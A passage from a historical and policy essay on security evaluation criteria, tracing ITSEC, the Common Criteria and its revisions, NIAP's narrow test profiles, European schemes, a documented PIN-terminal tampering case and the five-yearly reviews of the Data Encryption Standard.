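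Quoting only half of an ITSEC rating could cause the opposite mistake. Version 3 of Microsoft's Windows NT received a C2 in 1995 and an E3 in 1996. E3 corresponds to B1's level of assurance, so a buyer who converted the E3 alone might have expected mandatory access control, which B1 requires but the C2 rating did not cover.

All of this assumes that the levels matched, and the US government paid for an experiment to find out. *Report on the TMACH Experiment* (Flahavin, Eisen and colleagues, 1997) describes how British and German laboratories evaluated Trusted Mach, an American operating system aimed at class B3, against the corresponding ITSEC rating of F-B3 with E5. One goal was to learn whether a single set of documents could satisfy both schemes. The laboratories started in September 1991, while the developer was still designing the system, and had to wait for its documents. The product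 was not stable enough for them to plan the full evaluation until September 1996. Four months later the developer cancelled it. The experiment showed the Americans how European evaluation worked, but after more than five years it had not produced a pair of ratings to compare.

### The provisional period that nobody closed

The four countries issued ITSEC 1.2 in June 1991 for operational use during "a provisional period of two years". Evaluators could issue real certificates under it, and the countries would use the experience to review and develop the text. They also warned users that further international harmonisation might change it. The Orange Book had no review date, so ITSEC is a useful test of whether having one helps.

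The two years ended in June 1993. That December, ECMA still expected a final version 2.0 by the end of the month. Version 2.0 apparently never appeared, since Flahavin and colleagues still cited version 1.2 in July 1997.

The main reason was probably that the same governments began work on the Common Criteria in June 1993. Their announcement listed improvements suggested by ITSEC's users among the material for the new text. The users' experience therefore went into the Common Criteria instead of a revised ITSEC, and evaluators had to keep using the existing ITSEC until the new criteria were ready.

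European Union ministers meanwhile adopted the Council of the European Union's *Recommendation of 7 April 1995 on common information technology security evaluation criteria* (1995), which EU Monitor's *Recommendation 1995/144* traces to a Commission proposal of 1992. The ministers recommended applying ITSEC 1.2 for "an initial period of two years", followed by another review, although it had already been in use for almost four years. EU Monitor records no end date for the recommendation.

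Evaluators had to interpret ITSEC before it was revised, and by mid-1993 German and British authorities had already interpreted parts of it differently. The countries published a common evaluation manual that September and a joint library of interpretations in July 1996. Britain's *Certified Product List* says that some functionality classes based on the 1985 Orange Book later changed to follow American interpretations of it, so Europe took on some of the Orange Book's criteria creep along with its classes. Buyers could, however, see from the British certification reports when evaluators had used a revised class.

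A review date therefore does little unless somebody has the job of revising the text and the staff to do it. The ITSEC countries gave their experts a larger project just as the review fell due. A provisional Orange Book could also have gone unrevised, although the Center alone owned its text and would not have needed four governments to agree on a new edition.

### Replacing the Orange Book in North America

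The National Research Council recommended in 1991 that new US criteria keep the security functions of C2 or B1 and add requirements for integrity, availability and networks. This was meant to reconcile less bundled criteria with vendors' existing investments. The council also wanted a cheaper evaluation process, in which independent experts would review a product's design and much of the evidence about the finished code would come from audits and reports of faults in use.

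The council was much bolder about the Trusted Network Interpretation, the 1987 book that applied the Orange Book to networks. It recommended restructuring the book because it was too new to have attracted much investment. The network book had serious flaws too, but revising it would have upset few vendors. The two recommendations show how lock-in grows as vendors invest in a set of criteria.

Canada published its own criteria in early 1993, combining ideas from ITSEC and the Orange Book. An earlier draft had graded integrity and availability in steps, which the council preferred to ITSEC's single classes. The Canadians had tried splitting assurance into small, separate requirements, but found this too complex and went back to complete sets.

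In the United States, NIST and the NSA jointly drafted the Federal Criteria. *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, from the US evaluation programme, dates the draft to December 1992, and most readers received it in January 1993. Its main new idea was the "protection profile", a description of what a group of buyers needs from a type of product. A group of banks, for example, could write one profile for the operating systems they wanted to buy, and any vendor could build to it. Authors would assemble profiles from a catalogue of small requirements called components.

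The drafters tried to protect existing investments by including profiles that imitated the old classes. CS1 corresponded to C2, and LP1 to LP4 corresponded to B1, B2, B3 and A1.

Manufacturers did not want another set of criteria. According to ECMA, once ITSEC appeared, companies that sold worldwide no longer knew which criteria to build for, or whether a customer elsewhere would accept the result. They feared having to evaluate the same product more than once. ECMA reported that one evaluation could cost 10 to 40 percent of a product's development budget, or millions of dollars.

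ECMA's members had an interest in less outside evaluation, and the report argued for letting vendors do more of the testing. It also overstated at least one number, putting Orange Book evaluations at "several hundred" by 1993, while Lipner's count gives 35. But its complaint about duplication was sound, and the governments accepted it.

### What reviewers said about the draft Federal Criteria

About 120 organisations sent in more than 20,000 comments on the draft. NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* (1993) records the meeting of some 128 people in Maryland on 2 and 3 June 1993 to discuss them. The organisers opened by announcing that the two agencies would work with Canada and Europe on common criteria instead of finishing the draft. The agencies would contribute the best parts of the draft and the comments.

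The most frequent complaint was that the draft did not cover networks, distributed systems, encryption or personal computers. The organisers left these subjects out of the detailed sessions because there was no text to discuss, but participants kept raising them and considered any criteria that omitted them severely deficient. Ten years after the Orange Book came out, the government's proposed replacement still had the same gap.

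Participants also said that the imitation profiles did not match the old classes. One vendor had a network component rated A1 that would have failed LP4, the profile meant to replace A1. Another had a B2 product that would have met the new profile's functional requirements but not its assurance requirements. Small changes in wording caused problems, and in some places adding an "s" to a word altered a requirement. One group suggested copying the Orange Book's exact language into the profiles first and updating it later. Protecting vendors' investment, as the council had advised, was harder than it sounded because a product built to one exact text may fail a paraphrase of it.

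Participants broadly supported unbundling and protection profiles, but support for the components was much weaker. More than two-thirds of the components did not appear in any of the draft's example profiles. Some participants worried that authors would combine requirements that were sound separately but conflicted with each other. For example, fault tolerance often requires data to travel by many routes, while preventing leaks requires restricting data to a few known routes.

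Suppliers worried about the commercial effect of profiles. One argued that having more profiles would make the Common Criteria less likely to get products to market, because demand for secure products was already weak and many profiles would split it further. Others expected the cost of writing a profile to keep the number down. Neither side had much evidence, since nobody had yet used profiles to buy anything.

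Two proposals dealt directly with how criteria change after publication. One group wanted the registry of profiles to keep a "legislative history" for each profile, showing how officials had resolved its ambiguities. The Orange Book had no such record. The people who wrote it were still active in the field, but others no longer believed their accounts of what they had meant. Another group wanted to publish evaluation procedures separately from the criteria, because the procedures needed to change more often. The agencies could then have improved the evaluation process, which one session dismissed as "a ten year experiment that has failed", without reopening the requirements.

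### What the Common Criteria kept and dropped

The Common Criteria kept protection profiles from the American draft and security targets from ITSEC. Workshop participants had already worked out that a profile would describe what buyers want, and a target would describe what one product offers and how. The Common Criteria also kept a catalogue of components but added seven fixed levels of assurance, EAL1 to EAL7. Julian Straw, a British evaluator, had complained at the workshop that the American draft had 28 assurance components and no fixed levels that profile authors had to use, which he did not look forward to explaining to customers.

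Overbeek (1995), in *Common Criteria for IT Security Evaluation*, describes compatibility with the earlier criteria as a primary goal, meant to protect existing investments. Compatibility sometimes outweighed what users had asked for. Participants in the workshop session on commercial security had said that CS1 did not reflect users' needs and should not be used. Eighteen months later, the first public draft of the Common Criteria included an example profile called CC/CS1, because it corresponded to C2 and its European and Canadian equivalents.

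The sponsors left out some matters on which governments were unlikely to agree or had not yet done the work. They excluded encryption algorithms, which they treated as a national concern, although version 2.0 did cover how products use and manage encryption keys. They left the evaluation method to a separate document. They also gave up on a central registry of approved profiles. According to the Common Criteria Project Sponsoring Organisations' brochure on version 2.0, linked national registries would replace it.

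NIST's November 1998 bulletin *Common Criteria* treats the new ratings EAL2 to EAL7 as generally equivalent to the assurance of the old ratings C2 to A1, but warns that no exact conversion exists. The equivalence matches six levels to five classes.

### From a six-month plan to an international standard

European officials discussed the American draft in Brussels in February 1993 and decided that a common text was now feasible. The governments gave a six-member editorial board six months to write the first draft. They planned to start that autumn and finish in the spring of 1994, but the work took much longer.

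| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1990 | ISO begins work on international security criteria |
| June 1993 | Seven government bodies from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US start the Common Criteria project |
| November 1994 | Draft 0.9 goes to experts, with four of the seven assurance levels fully described |
| January 1996 | Version 1.0 |
| April 1998 | Version 2.0 |
| October 1998 | ISO's working group approves the final draft; governments sign a mutual recognition arrangement |
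| 1999 | ISO/IEC 15408 |

Some of the delay was useful. The sponsors ran trial evaluations with version 1.0 and held a public review, then revised the text extensively before asking ISO to adopt it. The Orange Book's managers, by contrast, had fixed its wording before they completed an evaluation under it.

ISO had started work three years before the joint project, but NIST says the seven government bodies did nearly all the writing. From 1994, ISO's working group adopted successive versions of their text as its own drafts. At the 1993 workshop, participants had described ISO as slow and said it usually worked from documents others had written. The governments had worried that ISO might finalise a standard before they had agreed among themselves, so they planned to keep the two texts aligned.

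This is good evidence against simply waiting for an international body. If the national agencies had waited in 1990, ISO would have had much less to work with, and evaluators would have had no international standard to use until 1999. But publishing separately also meant that governments spent years reconciling ideas their agencies had developed apart, and much of the new text's complexity came from trying to stay compatible with all of them.

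Mutual recognition came slightly before the standard. On 5 October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US agreed to accept many of each other's Common Criteria evaluations. The Netherlands, which had helped write the criteria, did not sign at that point.

### Smith's count of 242 evaluations

The best available measure of how vendors responded is in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* by Smith, the engineer who had worked on LOCK. Smith found 242 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1999 in official lists from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Those lists also mentioned evaluations in Canada, France and Germany, but Smith did not use those countries' own lists, so the count may miss some of their evaluations.

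Evaluations averaged three a year in the 1980s, more than ten a year from 1990 to 1993, and 30 a year from 1994. Most of the growth came from ITSEC, which accounted for 70 percent of the evaluations completed in 1999. There were usually about five Orange Book evaluations a year. Lipner counted 76 of them up to 1998, which would be a little under a third of Smith's count of all evaluations, though the two counts come from different records.

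The Common Criteria's share was 25 percent in 1998. For 1999, Smith gives 17 percent in the abstract and 19 percent in the body of the paper. At around 30 evaluations a year, the difference is less than one product.

Smith gives several reasons for ITSEC's lead. Vendors could match an evaluation to what their product already did, and commercial laboratories could take on more work than the Center's own staff. Britain also enforced its rules on buying evaluated products, whereas the United States did not. Cost mattered too. One vendor put a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s at $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a roughly comparable E3 or EAL4 evaluation was $1 million. These informal estimates are better evidence that B1 evaluations cost more than of how much more they cost.

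Since 1987, repeat evaluations had made up an average of 38 percent of each year's total. Some covered new versions of a product, such as the three versions of the SEVMS operating system that Digital Equipment evaluated between 1994 and 1996. Others were the double evaluations that manufacturers complained about, as with Windows NT. Smith does not separate the two, so the 38 percent is an upper limit on duplication between countries and probably well above the true figure.

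Evaluations also moved out of the United States. American laboratories and the Center performed less than half of them from 1993 and less than a quarter after 1996, even though American companies led the industry. In late 1999, US laboratories' first estimates for Common Criteria work were two to three times as high as British ones, and it took long negotiations to narrow the gap. Vendors who already had a European rating also saved money by returning to the same laboratory with the next version, because it already knew the product. Switching to new criteria or a new country meant paying another laboratory to learn it. This form of lock-in has little to do with the quality of the criteria's text.

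That helps explain why most vendors still chose ITSEC in 1999, a year after governments had agreed to recognise Common Criteria results. In the United States, vendors could no longer use the old criteria for new products, because the Center had stopped doing Orange Book evaluations.

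## How the Common Criteria were revised after 1999

In the years after 1999, vendors moved from ITSEC to the Common Criteria, and it became clear that countries could agree on criteria and still certify weak products. The governments revised the criteria and later changed which evaluation results they would recognise. Some also set up other kinds of evaluation alongside the Common Criteria.

### How an evaluation works

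Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to several governments. It may start from a protection profile that buyers have written for firewalls. The company then writes its own security target, which also defines which parts of the firewall the evaluation will cover. It chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to check the product and its documents against the target. A national certifier, such as Germany's BSI, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate, which the other countries in the recognition arrangement accept.

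The company could also write a target without using a profile. This made the criteria flexible enough for almost any product, but it let the company leave a weak feature out of the target, so the certificate did not cover that feature.

The target also specifies one of the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). *Under attack*, a Route Fifty news article from the 2000s, counted, by level, 186 products that had passed evaluation in the United States.

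| Level | Official name | US products |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 5 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 90 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 33 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 53 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 3 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 0 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 2 |

At that time countries recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, which covered all but five of these products. A higher level means only that the laboratory did more analysis, so a firewall certified at EAL4 could protect against fewer threats than one at EAL2 if its vendor claimed less protection in its security target.

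Evaluation laboratories spent much of their time on documents, and below EAL4 they did not have to read any source code. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that evaluators were testing the paperwork and not the product. This was an exaggeration, since laboratories ran some tests even at EAL1 and read part of the source code at EAL4.

### The PIN terminals

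The best-documented failure involved the terminals into which British shoppers typed their card PINs. In their 2008 study *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson took apart two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they had bought online for less than $20 each.

When a customer inserted a card, the card sent its account details to the terminal, and the terminal sent the PIN to the card for checking. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that did not encrypt either message. Anyone who recorded both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it with the PIN at cash machines abroad, and at some in Britain.

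Visa had approved both terminals. Under its rules, a terminal could pass if defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, or if fitting a PIN-stealing bug would cost that much, take more than ten hours, or lead to detection. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. That profile required a terminal to detect a tapping device with high probability, or respond automatically to protect the data.

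Both terminals protected the banks' encryption keys fairly well. The Ingenico had a switch to detect opening and a mesh of fine wires to detect drilling, but it also had a compartment at the back for optional cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's wall and reached a point on the circuit board that carried the bank card's data. For the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. With practice, either tap took minutes to attach. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

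In November 2007, the researchers had sent their findings to the organisations responsible. Visa and Ingenico never answered their questions. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said that the attack was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It also said few criminals had tampered with terminals in Britain, although the researchers knew of two court cases in which prosecutors alleged that tampering had been used to steal eight-figure sums. APACS kept the terminals in use and would not name the laboratory or release its report.

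GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Britain's Common Criteria scheme, gave a different answer. A laboratory had "evaluated" the Ingenico terminal, but no national certifier had checked the laboratory's work and "certified" the terminal. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, explains that GCHQ did not know about the terminal and that APACS had approved it itself. GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification, so APACS was free to call the terminal "Common Criteria Evaluated".

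This weakens the case as evidence against the official scheme, because a national certifier might have caught the fault. The case is stronger evidence against the requirements themselves. The researchers also proposed an attack in which a criminal slips a thin circuit board into the card slot. They had not built one, but they doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could stop it. If they were right, no such terminal could meet the profile, and a laboratory had to either fail them all or pass some that did not comply. Encrypting the PIN would have avoided much of the problem, but the banks had chosen cards that could not do it, saving perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts.

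Experts already knew about the weakness. Yang and colleagues had described the same classes of attack in a survey they carried out mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico's engineers. But nobody was responsible for using that knowledge to improve the profile or re-examine terminals already in shops.

Drimer and colleagues also blamed the practice of letting manufacturers choose and pay their laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. Certifiers could take away a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case where this had happened. They proposed making careless supervision cost the certifiers money. For products the public had no choice but to rely on, certifiers would pay outsiders $10,000 for each flaw found at EAL3 and $100,000 for each one at EAL4.

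### Whether evaluated products were safer

One case cannot show how evaluated products perform in general. Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others" once researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s. Lipner ran Microsoft's secure-development programme and was well placed to judge, but gives no figures and cites only a talk at a 2008 Common Criteria conference.

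In *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) examined the US scheme on behalf of the Defense and Homeland Security departments. They concluded that NIAP provided a useful and significant service, but they could not gather enough data on its costs and benefits to make a business case. They also found no alternative that was clearly and measurably better. Two months later, government auditors criticised NIAP for offering no metrics or evidence that the Common Criteria improved product security, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006).

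After seven years, the US government still could not tell whether the evaluations worked. This made the criteria harder to revise, because the people revising them knew a lot about wasted effort from vendors' and certifiers' complaints but had little data on which requirements stopped attacks.

### The version 3.0 trial

In *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, a summary from June 2005, the governments described their first major revision since 1999 and admitted several faults in version 2:

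- A security target could pass evaluation and still be useless to buyers.
- Evaluators repeated some work without learning anything new.
- They had to analyse every part of a product's security functions, including parts "that no security professional would ever bother with".
- Vendors did not have to explain why an attacker could not bypass or corrupt those functions.

Version 3.0 required that explanation and let evaluators concentrate on the most critical parts. It also replaced the 354-page catalogue of functional requirements, which had 11 classes, with one of about 130 pages and six classes. The governments planned to release the draft for comment in July 2005 and encourage trial evaluations before publishing a final version in 2006.

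The final text, version 3.1, came out in September 2006. It kept much of the draft's new approach to assurance but went back to the old functional catalogue and its 11 classes. One reason was probably the work of switching. The new catalogue could express the old requirements, but often in different terms, so authors would have had to rewrite their profiles and vendors their targets. Vendors had raised a similar problem with the draft Federal Criteria in 1993.

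Because the governments issued version 3.0 as a trial, they could drop half of the revision before anyone depended on it. However, the functional catalogue they had called too complicated stayed in use. Version 3.1 lasted 16 years, with occasional new releases.

### Why the United States chose narrow tests

Lipner writes that some national schemes began to question the whole process as early as 2005. They eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit.

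NIAP acted on this before the other countries had agreed on what to do. In early 2010 it announced that it would accept a product only if the vendor followed a US protection profile. If none existed, it would consider the product only at EAL2. Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* called the policy a step back from mutual recognition. Around 2012 NIAP stopped using assurance levels for its certificates.

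Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* reported NIAP's reasons. Two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach very different results, depending on what they chose to measure. Janine Pedersen, NIAP's director, said that the levels were meant to fit every technology and had produced "much more of a paperwork exercise" than a test of the product.

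A NIAP profile covers one type of product and sets out the features it needs and the tests for them. For example, a profile might require the evaluator to offer the product an expired certificate and confirm that it refuses to connect, rather than judge whether the design documents give enough confidence in its encrypted connections. Two laboratories should then get the same answer, and the tests are also quicker. NIAP wanted to finish each evaluation as the product went on sale, and managed this with Samsung's Galaxy S4 and S5 phones.

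For the same reason, NIAP stated on 17 March 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. According to Lipner, NIAP would instead limit evaluations to tightly specified tests of particular features. The judgement is plausible, because an operating system contains millions of lines of code and a laboratory could spend a year on one without examining most of the places an attacker might find a flaw.

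NIAP has also revised its narrower text often. The revision history in its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) begins with a major rewrite in August 2015 and lists four more versions by September 2022. The 2018 version incorporated a batch of interpretations, which NIAP calls "Technical Decisions". Unlike the Orange Book's interpretations, these became part of the published text.

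Some evaluators thought NIAP had gone too far. An evaluator with 30 years' experience argued in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that an evaluation which amounts to a checklist "has no value at all", because nobody looks at the substance. Because atsec earns money from evaluations, it had an interest in the more expensive kind. But the objection has some force, since fixed tests find only the faults their writers thought of. A checklist would have caught the hole in the Ingenico's compartment only if somebody had thought to look there.

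Narrow profiles can also leave out a product's main purpose. In February 2025 NIAP began requiring every profile to cover the main purpose for which a vendor markets the product, according to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*. Some earlier profiles probably didn't cover it.

### The 2014 recognition agreement

The other countries moved partway towards the American approach. Their management committee set out the plan in September 2012, and 26 governments ratified a new recognition agreement on 8 September 2014, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

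Under the old agreement, governments recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. Under the new one, they recognise certificates above EAL2 only if the vendor followed a "collaborative protection profile". Governments, vendors and laboratories write these profiles together, and each profile specifies the tests for a type of product. Other countries treat an EAL4 certificate issued without such a profile as EAL2. The governments allowed three years for the change.

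They wanted comparable results that another laboratory could reproduce, without higher costs or delays for vendors. They also wanted one set of requirements for each type of product, because vendors had to certify products several times against similar national requirements. The new agreement was partly meant to fix this problem, which the American decision of 2010 had made worse.

It also let the detailed requirements change faster than the common text. The first collaborative profiles, for disk encryption, firewalls and network devices, came out in February 2015. The group responsible for network devices published version 2.0 of its profile in May 2017, version 2.1 in September 2018, and version 3.0 by December 2023.

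First editions took much longer. The group working on components that store encryption keys started in April 2016 and published its profile in September 2020. The first requirements for databases went out for comment in October 2016, and the finished profile followed in June 2020. A country that needed to test one of these products in 2017 still had to use its own profile or a general assurance level.

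Since June 2019, the governments have also archived each certificate after five years unless the certifier extends it. A vendor therefore cannot keep using an old result indefinitely, even if the criteria stay the same.

### The 2022 edition

The common text changed slowly. ISO and the governments began separate reviews in early 2016, and the new edition, CC:2022, came out in November 2022.

One of the 2022 edition's additions had been through a trial. In 2017 the governments issued an addendum on "exact conformance", which requires a vendor's target to contain the requirements of a profile and no others. This matters for narrow tests, because laboratories can compare results only if they test the same things. The governments asked for comments by the end of 2017, extended the trial by a year, and then put the rule into the new edition. ITSEC's provisional period had produced no new edition,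 but this trial covered a single rule, which could be added to a larger revision already under way.

Corrections to the new edition followed in February 2024. By June, a draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC (2024), was open for comment. Its list of changes included fixes for "several errors, mistakes and typos" that remained after more than six years of work on the earlier edition.

### France's fixed-time evaluation

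Some national bodies looked for alternatives to the Common Criteria. France started one in 2008, the *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (CSPN), or first-level security certification. The French cybersecurity agency fixes how long an evaluation lasts rather than which tests it includes. A laboratory typically has 25 working days, plus 10 if the product uses encryption, to check that the product does what its vendor claims and then try to break it.

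The vendor knows roughly what the evaluation will cost and when it will end. The evaluator can spend the time on whatever looks weakest, which gives a better chance of finding an unexpected fault like the one in the Ingenico. But the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill, and an evaluator who finds nothing may have run out of time. Two laboratories may also find different flaws, which was NIAP's complaint about the assurance levels.

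Germany, Spain and the Netherlands introduced similar schemes. In 2022 CEN and CENELEC published EN 17640, a European standard for fixed-time evaluation. Each scheme chooses from its set of evaluation tasks according to how much assurance the scheme needs. By then France had been certifying products this way for 14 years. It had not needed other countries' agreement to start, and CEN and CENELEC could draw on several national schemes when they wrote the standard.

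Britain's National Cyber Security Centre instead stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in October 2019, saying that evaluations of individual products were becoming less relevant to security and that few vendors or buyers wanted them. It still recognises other countries' certificates and helps write collaborative profiles.

### The EU's own scheme

The European Union based its certification scheme, the EUCC, on the Common Criteria, and the scheme came into use in February 2025, according to QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*. The EUCC replaces the national Common Criteria schemes of EU members, but countries outside the EU can still recognise its results through the wider agreement. The testing company atsec reports that its certification body has already started several EUCC projects.

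The EU scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high". The regulation's text, reposted by Glama, bases them on how hard the evaluator searches for vulnerabilities. The EU has therefore kept the deeper evaluations that NIAP gave up.

Two certificates dated 1 June 2026, both listed in the research database sec-certs, show how much the approaches now differ. France issued an EUCC certificate at EAL4+, valid for five years, for software used in electronic identity documents. The United States issued a certificate at EAL1, valid for two years, for the software in a Juniper network switch.

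The difference partly reflects what the countries certify. Chips and smart cards account for about a third of all Common Criteria certificates, according to sec-certs. A long examination makes more sense for a chip than for an operating system, because a chip is much smaller, its maker may be unable to repair it after sale, and a thief can take it to a laboratory. This is a reason to let the depth of evaluation vary between products, even when countries share a vocabulary and catalogue.

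### What mutual recognition saved

The main defence of the Common Criteria is mutual recognition. At a conference that Route Fifty covered in 2010, Lipner called it the "jewel in the crown" for vendors. Cisco, which sells network equipment worldwide, argued that governments should reform the Common Criteria because the alternative was a patchwork of national requirements.

Five countries signed the first arrangement in 1998, 26 ratified the 2014 agreement, and Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025. In March 2023, only 18 participants could issue certificates. The others accept certificates without paying for a scheme of their own, and Britain now does the same. On 24 August 2026, the sec-certs dataset contained 6,788 certificates.

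These numbers show wide use, but not how much money vendors saved. Many certificates cover new versions of the same product, and some vendors would never have sought a second national rating. But at Smith's estimate of $1 million for an EAL4 evaluation, a vendor that would otherwise have repeated one in two more countries could have saved up to $2 million.

Recognition also has limits. The US rule of 2010 meant that a foreign certificate might not help a vendor sell to American defence agencies, and American civilian agencies did not have to buy evaluated products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security accepts certificates from every member but tells buyers not to judge a product's risk by its evaluation alone.

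Mutual recognition lowers the cost of evaluation without improving its quality. If buyers can learn little from a certificate about how well a product will withstand attack, governments could save vendors even more money by not requiring one.

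## The Data Encryption Standard and its five-year reviews

The US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 for encrypting its unclassified data. Anyone could estimate how hard DES would be to break from the cost of trying every possible key, whereas the Common Criteria never gave governments a good measure of this for certified products. The government promised to review DES every five years and did so, but it did not withdraw the standard until 2005, seven years after outsiders had built a machine that broke it.

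### Ciphers and key lengths

DES is a cipher, a procedure for turning readable data into unreadable data and back. It takes 64 bits (0s or 1s) at a time and scrambles them in 16 rounds using a key. The procedure is public, so the protection depends on keeping the key secret.

An attacker can always try to guess the key. If a bank starts every message with the same heading, the attacker can encrypt that heading under one key after another until the result matches the start of an intercepted message. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 million billion. On average, the attacker has to try half of them. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would take 256 times as long to find.

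### Why the key had 56 bits

NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), asked the public for ciphers in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM submitted one, and the NSA evaluated it for the bureau. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The committee's staff also concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM considered the key more than adequate for commercial use.

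Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, objected before the standard was final. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls suspecting that the NSA would not want a national standard too strong for it to break. In October 1975 Hellman wrote to the bureau that DES was probably safe from commercial attackers but might be extremely vulnerable to an intelligence agency.

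Their proposed machine had a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would take 20 hours to try every key, and would find the right one in 10 hours on average. They estimated that the machine would cost $20 million and that each key it found would cost about $5,000, a figure that could fall to $50 within ten years. They wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Even eight more bits would have raised the price of an equally fast machine to about $5 billion, while eight fewer would have cut it to about $80,000.

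The bureau held two workshops in 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records what computer and chip engineers thought of the proposal. They estimated that a machine of that speed would cost $72 million, could not be ready before 1990, and had only a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. But they gave a 60 percent chance to a slower machine that would cost $13.5 million, be ready by 1982, and try every key in three months. By the bureau's own experts' estimate, then, an intelligence agency could probably find about eight DES keys a year within about five years of the standard's publication.

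Several engineers said that 56 bits was about the most they could fit on one chip, and that a longer key might delay products by a year or two. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. Smid and Branstad (1988), who both worked at the bureau, write in *The Data Encryption Standard*, however, that vendors and users agreed the key could have been longer at little extra cost, but thought 56 bits would meet their needs for 10 to 15 years. Some people also feared that a longer key would make products impossible to export.

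The second workshop covered the mathematics of the cipher. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records a consensus that the bureau should adopt DES. Participants considered 56-bit keys adequate "at present" for business and wanted work to continue on a replacement. This was a sensible way to publish an imperfect standard, provided that somebody worked on the replacement.

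### What each review decided

| Decision | Outcome | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Keep DES | NIST's later notices give none |
| January 1988 | Keep DES for five more years | Wide use, no adequate alternative, and enough security for that period |
| December 1993 | Keep the cipher, but allow software versions | Key search very unlikely, and protection expected to outlast the equipment |
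| October 1999 | Make Triple DES the preferred cipher and limit DES to existing systems | A machine had found a key by search |
| May 2005 | Withdraw DES | Security no longer adequate, and a faster, stronger cipher available |

The first review seems to have caused little argument. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a textbook by Schneier, describes it as passing "without a hitch".

For the second review, the bureau asked in March 1987 whether it should keep DES, withdraw it or limit it to certain uses, such as transferring money. It refused to consider technical changes to the cipher, so nobody could propose a longer key. Of the 33 organisations that replied, 31 wanted to keep DES. By then the main American clearing system for large bank payments was using DES to protect 560,000 messages a week, worth $1.5 trillion, and the Justice Department was installing 20,000 DES radios.

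The respondents had a good argument that no adequate alternative existed. The NSA had begun a programme in 1984 to replace DES with its own secret ciphers, sealed inside chips. Companies could not have run these ciphers in software, and foreign manufacturers probably could not have built them. Smid and Branstad warned that direct encryption between countries would be impossible for many uses. Withdrawing DES in 1988 would have left many organisations with either these chips or no approved protection.

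Balenson (1988) gives another reason in *DES IS ALIVE FOR ANOTHER FIVE YEARS!!*, an online summary of the decision: anything short of full approval would cast "serious unwarranted doubts" on DES for every use. This argument is weaker because it would count against admitting any limitation in a standard that people rely on.

Keeping DES in 1988 was still reasonable. Nobody had found a better attack than trying keys, which Smid and Branstad thought would cost tens of millions of dollars. They pointed out that an attacker could get around most security systems for much less. The 1976 workshop had recommended starting work on a public replacement, and the mistake was to reaffirm DES without doing so.

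The 1993 decision is harder to defend. That year Michael Wiener, a researcher at Bell-Northern Research, designed a key-search machine in detail using established technology. In *Efficient DES Key Search* (1994), he estimated that it would cost $1 million and take an average of 3.5 hours to find a key. Yet in *Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, issued on 30 December 1993, NIST called a successful key search "extremely unlikely in typical threat environments". NIST promised to consider stronger alternatives in 1998.

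NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) explains that in 1993 NIST thought the key would be long enough for the standard's expected life and that users could get more security from Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys. But NIST did not tell agencies they could use Triple DES until 1997.

Each reaffirmation also encouraged vendors to build more DES products. The government had validated 31 implementations by 1988 and 73 by March 1995, so switching became more expensive as the case for it grew stronger.

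### The 1998 key-search machine

In 1997 volunteers pooled computers across the internet and found a DES key in five months, winning a public contest. Another group took 39 days in early 1998. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, and two companies demonstrated a machine made of custom chips. It cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. The time it needed to search half the keys was therefore:

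2^55 keys ÷ 90 billion keys per second ≈ 400,000 seconds ≈ 4.6 days

It found its first contest key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of them.

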